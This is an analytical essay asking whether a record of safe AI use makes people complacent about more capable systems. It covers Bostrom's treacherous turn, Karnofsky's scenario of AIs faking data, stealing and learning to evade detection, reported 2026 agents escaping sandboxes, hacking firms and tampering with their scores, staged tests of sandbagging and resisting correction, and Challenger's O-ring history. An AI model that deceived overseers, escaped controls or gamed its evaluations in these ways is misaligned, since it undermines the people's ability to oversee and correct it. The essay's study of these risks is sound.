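# Does safe experience with AI make people less careful about more capable systems?

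## The worry that safe experience makes people less careful

Artificial intelligence (AI) became an everyday tool in the early 2020s, when chatbots that answer questions, write text and produce computer code reached the general public. These systems have made many mistakes, some of them harmful, but most users have come to no serious harm. Meanwhile, the leading developers have set out to build much more capable systems, up to "superintelligence", a machine that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. Some writers on the dangers of such machines worry that a long run of useful and mostly harmless AI may lead users, companies and governments to become less careful just as the systems become dangerous.

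The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a similar pattern at NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. People came to accept a departure from their own standards because no disaster had followed, and she called this "normalization of deviance." But the opposite expectation is at least as natural. People mostly get better at handling things with practice, and a society that encounters AI gradually may end up more careful than one that encounters it all at once.

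### Bostrom's scenario

The best-known version of this worry is a story in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the story, AI systems become more capable over years and decades. They operate trains, cars, household robots and military vehicles, and mostly do it well. Occasionally there is an accident, such as a driverless truck crashing into oncoming traffic or a military drone firing at civilians, and investigators trace it to an error of judgment by the AI in control. Some people call for tighter oversight and others for better systems with more common sense. The industry presses ahead and builds smarter systems, which do crash less and kill fewer bystanders. People conclude that "the smarter the AI, the safer it is", and the statistics support them.

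Then a research group comes close to general machine intelligence. It keeps its AI in a sandbox, a closed environment for testing, and the AI behaves better and better as its intelligence grows. Several things now make it hard to object. Earlier alarmists repeatedly predicted intolerable harm from robots and were wrong, and smarter systems have so far been safer. Large industries, national ambitions and scientific careers depend on the work. The researchers find the new system thrilling, and nobody wants to abandon most of a century's effort at the last step. The sandbox results are also excellent. So the researchers let the AI out, and catastrophe follows.

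People who trust more capable AI because weaker systems were safe have missed a change in the rule they were relying on. Bostrom writes that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous", and calls this reversal the treacherous turn. An AI whose aims conflict with its makers' has reason to cooperate while it is weak, since they can still shut it down, but loses that reason once it is strong. It need not be plotting from the start. In one of his examples, an AI's goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. For a long time it can do that only by giving good answers and earning money, until it becomes clever enough to work out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. In another, an AI malfunctions in a way that reassures its engineers. They study the failure, believe they have learned something, and put more trust in the next system they design, which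 pursues the same goal.

But Bostrom's researchers are careful. They test their system thoroughly right up to the end, and the tests mislead them. His lone objector is also up against money, careers and national rivalry, which would push the project forward even if nobody had drawn any lesson from the safe years. So when a company presses on after a long period without trouble, an outsider can't tell from that alone whether the safe record or the money was responsible.

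*Bostrom on Superintelligence (3)* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014) argues that this reasoning has a troubling consequence. If a dangerous AI would pass the same tests as a safe one, no amount of good behaviour could rule out the danger, and a threatening system might already exist and be waiting to act. The critic suspected that Bostrom would let a great deal of reassuring evidence lower the probability of danger, but did not find him saying so in the chapter. It seems right that such evidence should count for something, but how much depends on how likely a dangerous system would be to leave the same clean record.

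### Karnofsky's story

*How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023), an essay on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, gives a version closer to the AI that people now use. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, starts with customer-service bots that give false information about products, explain how to do illegal things, refuse reasonable questions and sometimes insult customers. The companies selling the bots train them by setting up situations likely to provoke this behaviour, penalising it and rewarding better answers. The problems become much rarer. Some observers celebrate, and conclude that the market takes care of safety because nobody can sell a bot that misbehaves.

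Later in Karnofsky's scenario, AI systems take over much of the work of scientific research, including research on AI, and new kinds of problems appear. One AI supports a new algorithm with faked data, and engineers use the algorithm for a while before they discover that it improves nothing. Another, instructed to make money, breaks into other people's bank accounts. Some systems manipulate the emotions of the people who train them. The companies apply the remedy that worked before, and the incidents again become rarer, this time because the systems have learned to avoid detection.

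The piece centres on an argument between two people at an AI company. One has a chart showing the frequency of worrying incidents falling sharply, and further with each more powerful system, so that a big enough model should have none. The other replies that cleverer systems might simply be better at not getting caught, and that the company ought to show that the risk is low before it continues, instead of waiting for someone to show that it is high. The first asks how anyone could show that when the methods for reading what goes on inside an AI are experimental, and adds that a less cautious competitor or other countries would build more powerful systems first. A request for a larger safety budget is also refused. Similar conversations take place in many companies over the years, while AI systems come to manage corporate finances, help draft laws and run fleets of drones.

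Karnofsky's story includes warning shots, incidents serious enough to show a larger danger while people can still avert it. They make people afraid again, but the fear doesn't help. AIs at a bank disable its security so that another AI can steal a fortune. A political party for AI rights takes over a small country, and many suspect that AIs have manipulated or bribed its members. People around the world demand an immediate halt, but others call the incidents anomalies and point to foreign rivals. By the time anyone has diagnosed one incident, developers have already greatly improved the AI behind it.

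He thinks the details are very unlikely to come true, and he says his case for fearing misaligned AI (AI with dangerous aims of its own) is far from conclusive. In *Success without dignity*, a companion essay, he says humanity has a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if efforts to prevent one hardly grow.

A reader of Karnofsky's story objected that people would not be so foolish. They might sleep in a self-driving car with a long safe record, but they would hardly let untested systems loose in the world with no one watching, especially when a court could hold them liable. Karnofsky answered that as AI improves, users will keep seeing it do what they ask and do it well, and do it better or faster the less they interfere. He said they would almost never see a downside, but that this does not mean there is none. The reader was unconvinced, since a crashed car or a broken website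 is hard to overlook and a bank that loses money will call the police, and asked what kind of failure could go unnoticed for months or years. Karnofsky gave the examples of programmers who cut corners that nobody discovers until later and officials who seem loyal while they plot a coup.

The reader's last objection is a good one. A bug can stay hidden without any cunning, but a hidden coup requires a system that understands its overseers and plans around them. The reader doubted that training on human feedback would produce such a system by accident. Karnofsky expected these abilities to develop as people pushed AI towards ever more ambitious tasks. Most of the disagreement is about whether failures will stay visible, because experience becomes a bad guide once they are hidden.

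### Alarm, vigilance, standards and trust

"Careful" covers alarm, vigilance and standards, and each can change without the others. *Alarm* is how dangerous people judge something to be and how much it worries them. *Vigilance* is what they do to catch trouble, such as checking, monitoring, testing and keeping to precautions. *Standards* are the rules that set what an organisation will accept. In a restaurant, a diner who worries about food poisoning while ordering the chicken feels alarm. A cook who checks every piece with a thermometer is vigilant, even if he feels no fear. The kitchen's rule that chicken must reach a certain temperature before it is served is a standard. After a year in which nobody falls ill, the diner may stop worrying while the cook keeps measuring. The cook may instead skip the thermometer on busy nights while the rule stays in place, or the owner may lower the required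 temperature.

Bostrom's story is mainly about alarm, since his researchers never stop testing. The argument over the chart is about standards, especially who has to prove what before the next system goes ahead. Karnofsky's answer to his reader is about vigilance, and describes how good results tempt people to take themselves out of the loop. Evidence about alarm, standards or vigilance is weak evidence about the other two. For example, a survey in which people say they worry less about AI does not show that they check it less.

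Checking less is not always a mistake. *Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how reliable a system is at the task. A driver has it if she lets the satnav choose her route through a city where it has always been right, but reads the signs herself at roadworks that the map may not include. *Complacency* is checking a machine less than its reliability and the stakes warrant, as when a driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign. Karnofsky and his reader both expected people to check less, but the reader was predicting calibrated trust and Karnofsky was predicting complacency.

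### The links of the argument

Stripped of its stories, the worry is a chain of five claims:

1. AI brings large benefits and little serious harm for a long time.
2. Its failures in that time are absorbed failures: they do some harm, people contain them, and business goes on as usual.
3. In response people become less alarmed or less vigilant, or their organisations lower their standards.
4. A successor arrives, a more capable system that inherits the trust its predecessors earned, and it differs from them in the way that matters.
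5. Vigilance is low at the time when danger is high.

The long period of benefit and the absorbed failures are matters of historical record. Researchers can study whether people relax in response through experiments, logs of real use, surveys and accident investigations. The claim about successors is harder to test. Researchers can compare one model with the next, but the system that Bostrom and Karnofsky fear most does not exist yet, so the claim about that system rests on arguments about what a capable AI with the wrong aims would do.

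The last claim is about timing, and no one can fully check it in advance. The argument breaks down if a dangerous system has an early, survivable failure that frightens people into checking again, even if all the earlier claims are true. But the argument doesn't strictly require people to become less vigilant, because checking that stays the same while the stakes rise is already complacency by the definition above.

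### The case for gradual release

The fullest statements of the other side come from OpenAI. Its policy, which it calls iterative deployment, is to release each system as it becomes ready, watch what happens, and use what it learns on the next. *Planning for AGI and beyond* gives an early version of the argument. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do roughly any cognitive task a person can. The paper says a gradual transition to AGI gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, experience the benefits and downsides for themselves, and put regulation in place.

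In *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, OpenAI argues that if AGI arrived in one sudden leap, the only way to prepare would be to treat weak systems with exaggerated caution, as practice. OpenAI says it took this approach with GPT-2, a text generator it at first held back for fear of misuse. If AI instead improves step by step, OpenAI argues, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". But OpenAI also makes a large concession, that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Bostrom and Karnofsky make a stronger version of this point about successors.

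In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that people will experience the singularity gradually. The singularity is the supposed moment when machine intelligence outpaces human understanding. Altman says that people marvel when a machine writes a beautiful paragraph, and very soon they ask when it will write a novel. In his words, "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". After some initial shock, he says, most people are pretty used to it. He expects plenty of mistakes and a few things that go really wrong, and he trusts a resilient society to learn from them quickly. He also says that the alignment problem, getting AI systems to act on what people really want, should be solved before superintelligence is made cheap and widely available.

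Getting used to something can mean adaptation, where people learn what a tool does and arrange their lives sensibly around it. It can also mean *habituation*, where people respond less and less to a signal they meet repeatedly without consequence. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, a newsletter reply to Altman's essay, Zvi took the second view, saying that people are used to AI in the sense that they have found ways to mostly ignore it. There is no way to tell from Altman's essay which is happening.

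The two sides can read the same event differently, as they do with GPT-2. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, called the old fear about releasing it a "misplaced worry", though one that led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, rejects that history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argues that the staged release of GPT-2 already was iterative deployment, and that many safety experts valued the caution given what was known at the time. Fortune (2025) reports that he also thinks OpenAI's 2025 statement tips the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His complaint has some force. The fact that GPT-2 did little harm is good evidence about GPT-2 but poor evidence that caution was the wrong policy before anyone knew the outcome.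 The same inference, from a safe outcome to the conclusion that caution was wrong, discredits the objector in Bostrom's story.

The best example so far of people learning from experience is in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). During limited internal use, a model built to work alone for long periods got around restrictions in ways that the company's tests had not anticipated. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added a monitor that reviews the whole course of the model's work, and then restored limited access. Here experience made people check more, but this is the company's own account, it covers only several weeks after the restart, and staff could see the failures. OpenAI also says that it has since tuned the safeguards to interrupt users less, without weakening them. This may well be caution matched to the actual risk, but a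 slide into complacency would look much the same in its first weeks. Whether Altman's principle of "relaxing constraints with more evidence" is sound depends on the evidence.

Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, gives a different argument against the worry. He thinks that stories of AI disaster rest on an "assumption of an inattentive humanity", and that events had already refuted it. By late 2023, while AI was still relatively harmless, there had been a US executive order, an international safety summit in Britain and a public warning from leading scientists about the risk of extinction from AI. He expects fear to grow and rules to tighten as systems spread. In one story he criticises, by Marius Hobbhahn, an AI-made virus kills about a thousand people, and the public forgets such news as quickly as an oil spill. Barnett agrees with Stefan Schubert, who replied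 that harm from a poorly understood technology that gets stronger every year would frighten people much more than an oil spill, which they understand.

Barnett also doubts that superficial tests would reassure anyone for long. He gives a 60 to 90 per cent chance that before 2035 the United States will adopt rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models, and he worries more about clumsy regulation than about none. This is a fair challenge to the claim that alarm falls, but it tells us less about whether the people who work with AI every day keep checking it, and Karnofsky's story also ends with the public alarmed. Adaptation also needs somebody to do the work. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* favours resilience through ordinary policymaking over emergency controls, but acknowledges that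 governments have so far been reluctant to invest in it.

### What evidence would favour each side

The worry gains support if people check a system less as months pass while its error rate and the stakes stay the same, or if they carry their trust over to a new model without testing it. It also gains support if people take fewer precautions after a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Among organisations, it gains support if a company loosens a safety rule after an uneventful period although nothing else has changed.

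The case for gradual release is stronger if people check a system less where it has proved reliable and more where it fails. Users would then become somewhat suspicious again with each new model. Companies that tightened their safeguards after an incident would still have them a year later, even with the next product due, and standards would rise along with capability.

Some findings that sound relevant favour neither side. People who check a machine less on a task it now does almost perfectly may be right to do so. People who say they are more worried may not have changed anything they do. And because competition can make a company skip precautions it still believes in, a lapse supports the worry only if the people responsible had come to think the precaution unnecessary because nothing had gone badly wrong.

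## What a record without disaster can and cannot show

Each year of using AI without serious harm is a little evidence that it is safe, just as each climb without a fall is a little evidence that a ladder is sound. People who worry less as this evidence builds up will sometimes be right. Whether they are depends mostly on the *hazard*, the probability of disaster in a given period or from a given generation of systems, and on whether that hazard stays the same.

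### When the hazard stays the same

Suppose doctors give a new drug to 300 patients and nobody has a bad reaction. The drug might still be dangerous, because a reaction that affects one person in 10,000 would probably not appear among 300. But the trial makes a high rate unlikely. If the true rate is p, the chance that none of n patients has a bad reaction is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper limit for p at the value that would give a clean result only 5 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a p of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

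Under the *rule of three*, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after n independent trials without a failure is about 3/n. If none of 300 patients reacts badly to a treatment, the bound is 3/300, or 1 per cent. If the true rate were 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no bad reactions in 300 patients would be only about 4.9 per cent. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound falls to 0.1 per cent.

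A good record can justify less checking. A bookkeeper who has checked 3,000 invoices sorted by an AI and found no mistakes can reasonably start checking only a sample, provided that the next invoices resemble the old ones and that she could have spotted a mistake. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a case where the new cases did not resemble the old ones. Epic, a maker of hospital software, had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate when Epic validated it, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, but a prediction is useful only before then.

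The rule also applies only when the failure rate is unknown. Someone who already knows the rate learns nothing more about it from a run without failures. For this reason, the physicist Richard Feynman compared trusting the space shuttle because of its past safe flights to taking comfort from surviving a first round of Russian roulette.

AI developers have begun to publish counts that can be used for this kind of reasoning. According to The New Indian Express' *Questions we aren't asking of AI* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three in which a model had got onto the internet and broken into a real company. That is about one run in 47,000. The article warns that "a rate is a promise", and at the same rate another million runs would bring about 21 more break-ins. This forecast assumes that future runs will be like past ones. Anthropic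 can lower the rate by closing the gaps that let the models out, but it will also test more capable models, which may be better at finding new gaps.

### When the hazard doubles

Suppose that the first generation of AI has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and that this chance doubles with each new generation. The chance of getting through the first five generations without a disaster is about 97 per cent (0.999 × 0.998 × 0.996 × 0.992 × 0.984). The sixth generation then has a 3.2 per cent chance of causing a disaster, which is more than the 3.1 per cent for the first five combined.

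Suppose someone can't tell whether she lives in this dangerous world or in a harmless one where the hazard is always zero, and she starts by giving each an even chance. After five generations without disaster, she should compare how likely that record was in each world. It was certain in the harmless world and 97 per cent likely in the dangerous one, so her probability of living in the dangerous world falls from 50 per cent to about 49.

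| Generation | Hazard in the dangerous world | Chance of no disaster so far | Her belief in the dangerous world after a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 99.7% | 49.9% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 99.3% | 49.8% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 98.5% | 49.6% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 96.9% | 49.2% |
| 6 | 3.2% | 93.8% | 48.4% |
| 7 | 6.4% | 87.8% | 46.8% |
| 8 | 12.8% | 76.6% | 43.4% |
| 9 | 25.6% | 57.0% | 36.3% |
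| 10 | 51.2% | 27.8% | 21.8% |

Her belief has hardly changed, but she ought to be much more alarmed than when she started. Before the first generation, she put the chance that it would bring disaster at 0.05 per cent, half of 0.1 per cent. Before the sixth, she puts it at about 1.6 per cent, roughly thirty times higher. A clean record eventually counts for a lot, as the last rows show, but few people in the dangerous world will have one by then, because about 72 per cent of such worlds would have met with disaster by the end of the tenth generation.

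Nobody has measured the hazard of AI, and these numbers are chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. The doubling also can't continue indefinitely, since an eleventh generation would have a hazard above 100 per cent. The even starting odds matter less than they seem to, because someone who started at 10 per cent would be at 9.7 per cent after the fifth generation. The result depends more on the assumptions that disaster comes without any smaller trouble beforehand and that each generation counts as one trial. Millions of conversations with one model provide a lot of evidence about that model, but for predicting what a new generation will do, five generations are five trials. After five trials without disaster, the 95 per cent upper bound on the hazard is still 45 per cent (the 3/n shortcut doesn't work for so few trials).

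If the hazard stays the same from one generation to the next, the ladder reasoning works, and each safe generation is a modest reason to relax about the next. If the hazard is falling, the case for relaxing is stronger. If it starts at 1.6 per cent and halves with each generation, the first five hazards are those of the doubling world in reverse order, so the chance of a clean record is the same 97 per cent. But the sixth generation has a hazard of 0.05 per cent, 64 times smaller than in the doubling world. People in these two worlds could have identical records, and they could not tell from the record alone whether to relax or worry. They would need evidence about how the hazard is changing.

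### Barnett's reply to Bostrom

Matthew Barnett, who doubts that humanity will be inattentive to AI, thinks people already have evidence against Bostrom's scenario, in which AI systems behave well while they are weak because good behaviour serves their plans. In an online exchange from the GPT-4 era, he argued that existing chatbots were plainly not doing this. He said they followed instructions as people intended them, let people shut them down and didn't pursue long-term goals unless trained to.

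Barnett anticipated the reply that chatbots like GPT-4 are weak systems, like the safe cars and trains in Bostrom's story. He said he wouldn't have made this argument about self-driving cars in 2019, however safe they were, because a car's software is narrow. A chatbot is general in the ways that Bostrom thought could be dangerous. It can explain what an off-switch is and what pressing it would do, yet it doesn't try to stay switched on. Barnett claimed that people who had expected this part of alignment to be hard should become significantly more hopeful. He did not claim that alignment was solved, or that GPT-4's good behaviour would carry over to a superintelligence.

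His opponent agreed that GPT-4 was not plotting, but didn't think this settled much. He thought GPT-4 might plausibly be like Bostrom's sponsor-pleasing AI, sincere for now but with a slightly wrong goal. He also said chatbots were only "a tiny bit agentic", with little ability to pursue an ambitious goal on their own over a long time, so the old warnings weren't about them. He expected resistance to human correction to become severe only once AI was good at pursuing such goals, when it would be too late or almost too late.

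Barnett reasonably answered that people can always say any well-behaved AI isn't the kind they were worried about. He also predicted that over the next few years models would become much more agentic and remain about as willing to accept correction. His opponent doubted that they could find a test to tell their views apart before it was too late.

The doubling example is only about disasters, whereas Barnett's evidence is how models behave, which gives us far more to observe. If half of all dangerous worlds would have produced visibly scheming models by now, seeing none should lower the worried person's estimate of danger from 50 per cent to about 33. If only one in twenty would have, the estimate should fall to a little under 49. Barnett's argument needs the proportion to be something like half, but his opponent believed it was something like one in twenty.

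*Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, a late-2025 essay, gives a reason to favour Barnett. It answers the objection that AIs don't try to seize power because they aren't yet clever enough to succeed. The essay argues that they also aren't clever enough to hide a scheme in their written reasoning unless developers train them to hide it, and that nobody has observed a model scheming to take over the world. On this view, there should be a clumsy stage in which bad intentions show. However, an AI might learn to deceive, and to judge its own chances, before it learned to take over. It would then wait until it expected to win, and people would see no clumsy first try. That is possible, but it requires the abilities to arrive in that order and the AI to want power in the first place.

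Models have become much more agentic since that exchange, so we can check Barnett's prediction against their behavior. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, says that no study has shown a released frontier model to have a lasting aim incompatible with human safety or control. This is Barnett's central claim, and it has held up. But the paper adds that in staged tests models have hidden their abilities, weakened oversight, resisted correction and used coercion when under pressure to reach a goal.

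AI agents, programs that take actions on their own, also caused trouble outside staged tests in 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, OpenAI had set hundreds of copies of an agent to solve hacking puzzles in separate closed environments. Some of the puzzles were effectively impossible. The agents found ways to communicate, divided up the work, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to satisfy the evaluation by other means, and some tried to interfere with their own scores. Nothing in this account suggests that they had been waiting for a chance to take over. Still, they don't fit Barnett's description of models that do what people want and almost nothing more, and anyone who became less careful because of that description should now become somewhat more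 careful.

### The continuity hypothesis

Narayanan and Kapoor expect warning signs for a different reason. In the 2025 essay they argue that an AI reaches important jobs only by succeeding at less important ones. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might break traffic laws or steal, and its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of something important. They treat deception as an important engineering problem. They say developers can look for it during testing, examine a model's internals, and use other AI systems to help detect it.

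In a September 2026 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they named this expectation the *continuity hypothesis* and claimed that the year's incidents supported it. The agents' misbehaviour came to light and received wide press coverage while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they did.

If the hypothesis is right, the doubling example omits the small failures that people could also learn from. Suppose that in the dangerous world a visible, survivable failure is thirty times as likely as a disaster. The chance of such a failure is then 3 per cent in the first generation, 6 in the second and 48 in the fifth, which gives about a 68 per cent chance of at least one over five generations. Someone who started at even odds of being in the dangerous world and saw no such failure could lower her estimate to about 24 per cent, compared with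 49 per cent if she considered only the absence of disaster. So continuity can make a record without failures reassuring, provided that small failures are much more common than disasters and that people notice them.

But the record up to late 2026 does include agents breaking out, which in this example is what someone should expect to see if the hazard is rising. Continuity gives people a chance to respond in time, but a small failure lowers the hazard of the next generation only if somebody acts on it. Narayanan and Kapoor want companies to be liable for what their agents do and to invest more in controlling those agents. They also admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is developing and testing a model, and had underestimated how fast AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity.

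The New Indian Express' *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, an opinion article, says that OpenAI's agents first got internet access within two weeks, during a training run, and administrator access within six. According to the article, staff noticed the agents only when they crashed a server, and the company needed about two months and Hugging Face's own disclosure to get a full picture. The other article in the same paper says that Hugging Face's alarms went off but ranked the intrusion too low to matter. If these accounts are right, the warning was survivable, as the hypothesis predicts, but not early, because it did not reach the people in charge before harm was done.

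People also can't learn much about later models from the agents' clumsiness. The Indian Express reports that some of the agents explored ways to alter or conceal parts of their activity. They were bad at hiding it, but a more capable model may be better, as the sceptic of the falling chart warned in Karnofsky's story.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has built a warning scale that runs from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 4. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines Level 1 as signs that appear only in research or controlled evaluations, and Level 2 as isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same problem. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* puts the 2026 incidents at Level 2. The scale is useful if the hazard rises through the levels in order and slowly enough for someone to act. It would give little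 warning of an AI that behaved well until it no longer needed to.

Even if AI progress is perfectly smooth, people will learn to manage AI while mistakes are survivable, and will have to rely on those lessons when mistakes no longer are. One participant makes this point in the online discussion of *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, which concerns a book whose thesis is that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The participant says that people would still have to generalise from one situation to the other, even if the change between them were continuous. Someone replies that the situations differ but may be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

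The reply is fair, because a difference between two situations doesn't by itself mean that lessons from one will fail in the other. But an American hairdryer that has worked for years can burn out in an Australian socket, which supplies about twice the voltage, and no amount of use in America would have revealed the problem. An engineer who knew about the voltage could have predicted it. The equivalent for AI would be understanding why a model behaves well, and for now people mostly have the record of its behaviour.

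Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Someone unsure whether they are in the doubling world or the harmless one is in the same position. The astronomers resolved their uncertainty by taking further measurements of the asteroid's path, and years without an impact would not have helped them do so.

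### Could preventing small failures make things worse?

If small failures are useful warnings, preventing them may be a mistake. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne take a related idea much further, arguing that safety measures as such may be dangerous. They present this as a puzzle, since the reasoning looks sound but hardly anyone will accept the conclusion.

They begin with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her falling, so it turns a few broken bones into a death, and a friend who cares about her should refuse. For AI, the argument has four premises:

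1. A safety failure will happen. (They suggest defining a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. AI is expected to be more powerful at its first failure if people adopt safety measures than if they don't.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't adopt the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments or using checklists in aircraft maintenance, they say, because these measures don't obviously make the next failure bigger.

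The doubling example shows when the reasoning works. Suppose a safety programme halves the hazard of every generation. The hazards become 0.05 per cent, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and so on, which is the old sequence delayed by one generation. People get one more generation of benefits and more time to prepare, but disaster is just as sure to happen eventually, and it comes from a more powerful system. In the world where the hazard starts at 1.6 per cent and keeps halving, by contrast, the hazards of all generations add up to about 3.2 per cent. The chance that disaster never happens is then about 97 per cent, so the first premise is false.

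Cappelen and colleagues accept that optimism of this kind would answer their argument. Fewer disasters alone wouldn't be enough, because the first one would come later and therefore be worse. Safety has to improve faster than danger grows, and they doubt that it can. Safety measures depend on fallible people, rules and off-switches, which limits their reliability. Safety also gets disproportionately harder to improve as it nears perfection, like hitting an ever smaller bullseye, while doing damage takes no precision. They don't think using AI to improve safety will solve this, because even if its powers to protect and to harm stay balanced on average, a brief imbalance could cause disaster.

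These are good reasons to doubt that the hazard will ever fall to zero, but the first premise is the much stronger claim that failure is certain whatever people do. If there is a real chance that safety work prevents failure altogether, that chance has to be weighed against the harm of postponing failure, and the argument is no longer conclusive.

Others might accept that failure is coming and try to soften it, as a net would soften the climber's fall. The philosophers don't object to ordinary measures of this kind, such as developing an antiviral against a virus that an AI is about to release. But they argue that softening failures faces the same obstacles as preventing them, and that it can also postpone failures or spread them out in time. Since damage grows steeply with power, the added damage from late failures would outweigh the damage avoided in early ones. They concede, however, that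 handles fixed to the rock would make a fall less likely and also give the climber something to grab on the way down, so climbing with handles might be a great idea even though she gets higher.

They also consider replies that look beyond the first failure. One is that the benefits of AI may outweigh even a final catastrophe, which they regard as a gamble on very uncertain gains. Another is that if the catastrophe is coming anyway, people might as well prevent the smaller horrors before it. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and only the village can be saved. Saving it is clearly right, even though the first attack will then be the larger one on the town. They concede that the overall effect of safety measures is complicated, but add that nobody can be sure the catastrophe will happen, and that safety may bring it closer because an AI that seems safe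 attracts investment, which speeds up development.

The reply most relevant to complacency is that people may learn more from a worse failure, as a climber may learn more from a broken ankle than from a bruise. A safety measure such as chalk may therefore lead to a worse first failure but a better lesson. The philosophers answer that if chalk is bad for one climb, it is bad for every climb, and that institutions may apply lessons too slowly to keep up. They admit that they can't refute someone who thinks one terrible failure would persuade people to stop climbing for good.

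This reply also bears on whether to let small accidents happen. The argument sets the threshold for failure at 10,000 deaths, far above the incidents people have absorbed so far, so it doesn't directly imply that anyone should let small accidents happen. It can be adapted to support allowing them, but only if people learn from them. If people get used to them instead, preventing them spares the victims and loses no lesson. Developers can also learn without the harm by deliberately provoking failures in closed tests, such as the staged tests that CSIS describes.

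How much a good safety record shows depends partly on whether safety measures remove faults or only hide them. In Karnofsky's story, companies penalise bad behaviour until it becomes rare, but some systems learn to avoid detection. The companies then move on to more powerful systems with the fault still in place and fewer signs of it. Finding out why a model misbehaved and removing the cause is less likely to leave a hidden fault.

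## What accident investigations found about accepted warning signs

Engineers knew for years about the fault that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger and killed its seven astronauts in January 1986. They measured the damage after repeated flights, wrote it up and discussed it with their managers, but the shuttle kept flying. Diane Vaughan later went through the records and developed the idea of normalization of deviance from this case.

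Vaughan (1997), summarizing her findings for forest firefighters in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, explains how departures from the design became normal at NASA. When the design did not perform as predicted, NASA's staff first treated this as a sign of danger, then officially reinterpreted it as acceptable. Her 1996 book on the accident describes a five-step cycle in which a signal of potential danger appears, officials acknowledge it, engineers review the evidence, officials accept the risk, and the shuttle flies. The next flight brings a new signal, and people compare it with what the last review accepted instead of with the original design.

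A homeowner can do the same with a crack in a wall. A builder says the crack is harmless. A year later it is slightly wider, and the owner compares it with last year's crack. After ten years of small changes, nobody remembers that the wall was supposed to have no crack.

### The O-rings

The space shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were built from stacked steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between segments, and putty was supposed to keep the burning gas away from them. Neither NASA nor its contractor, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch the rings. But in a 1977 test, four years before the first flight, pressure bent the joint open, although the design relied on it closing. Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, reported that leaving the design as it was would be "unacceptable". NASA fitted larger rings and thicker shims, then began flying the shuttle.

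Before each launch, NASA held a Flight Readiness Review, a series of meetings that began with the contractor and ended at headquarters. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems* lists the damage engineers found after each flight and describes how managers dealt with it in later reviews. Gas eroded a primary O-ring on twelve flights before Challenger's final flight.

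| Flight | Launch | Deepest erosion of a primary ring (inches) | Treatment in later reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2 | Nov 1981 | 0.053 | Not discussed before the next flight |
| 41-B | Feb 1984 | 0.040 | "Acceptable" |
| 41-C | Apr 1984 | 0.034 | Discussed lower down, not at headquarters |
| 41-D | Aug 1984 | 0.046 | "Allowable" |
| 51-C | Jan 1985 | 0.038 | "Acceptable risk" |
| 51-D | Apr 1985 | 0.068 | Not mentioned in any review |
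| 51-B | Apr 1985 | 0.171 | Problem "closed" |
| 51-G | Jun 1985 | 0.023 | Not mentioned in any review |
| 51-I | Aug 1985 | 0.064 | "Within experience base" |
| 61-A | Oct 1985 | 0.075 | "Within previously accepted experience" |
| 61-B | Nov 1985 | 0.039 | "No 61-B flight anomalies" |
| 61-C | Jan 1986 | 0.011 | "No 61-C flight anomalies" |

On two more flights, heat reached the rings without eroding them, so 14 of the 24 flights before the accident had some damage. The figures cover both the joints between segments, one of which failed on Challenger, and the joints at the nozzle.

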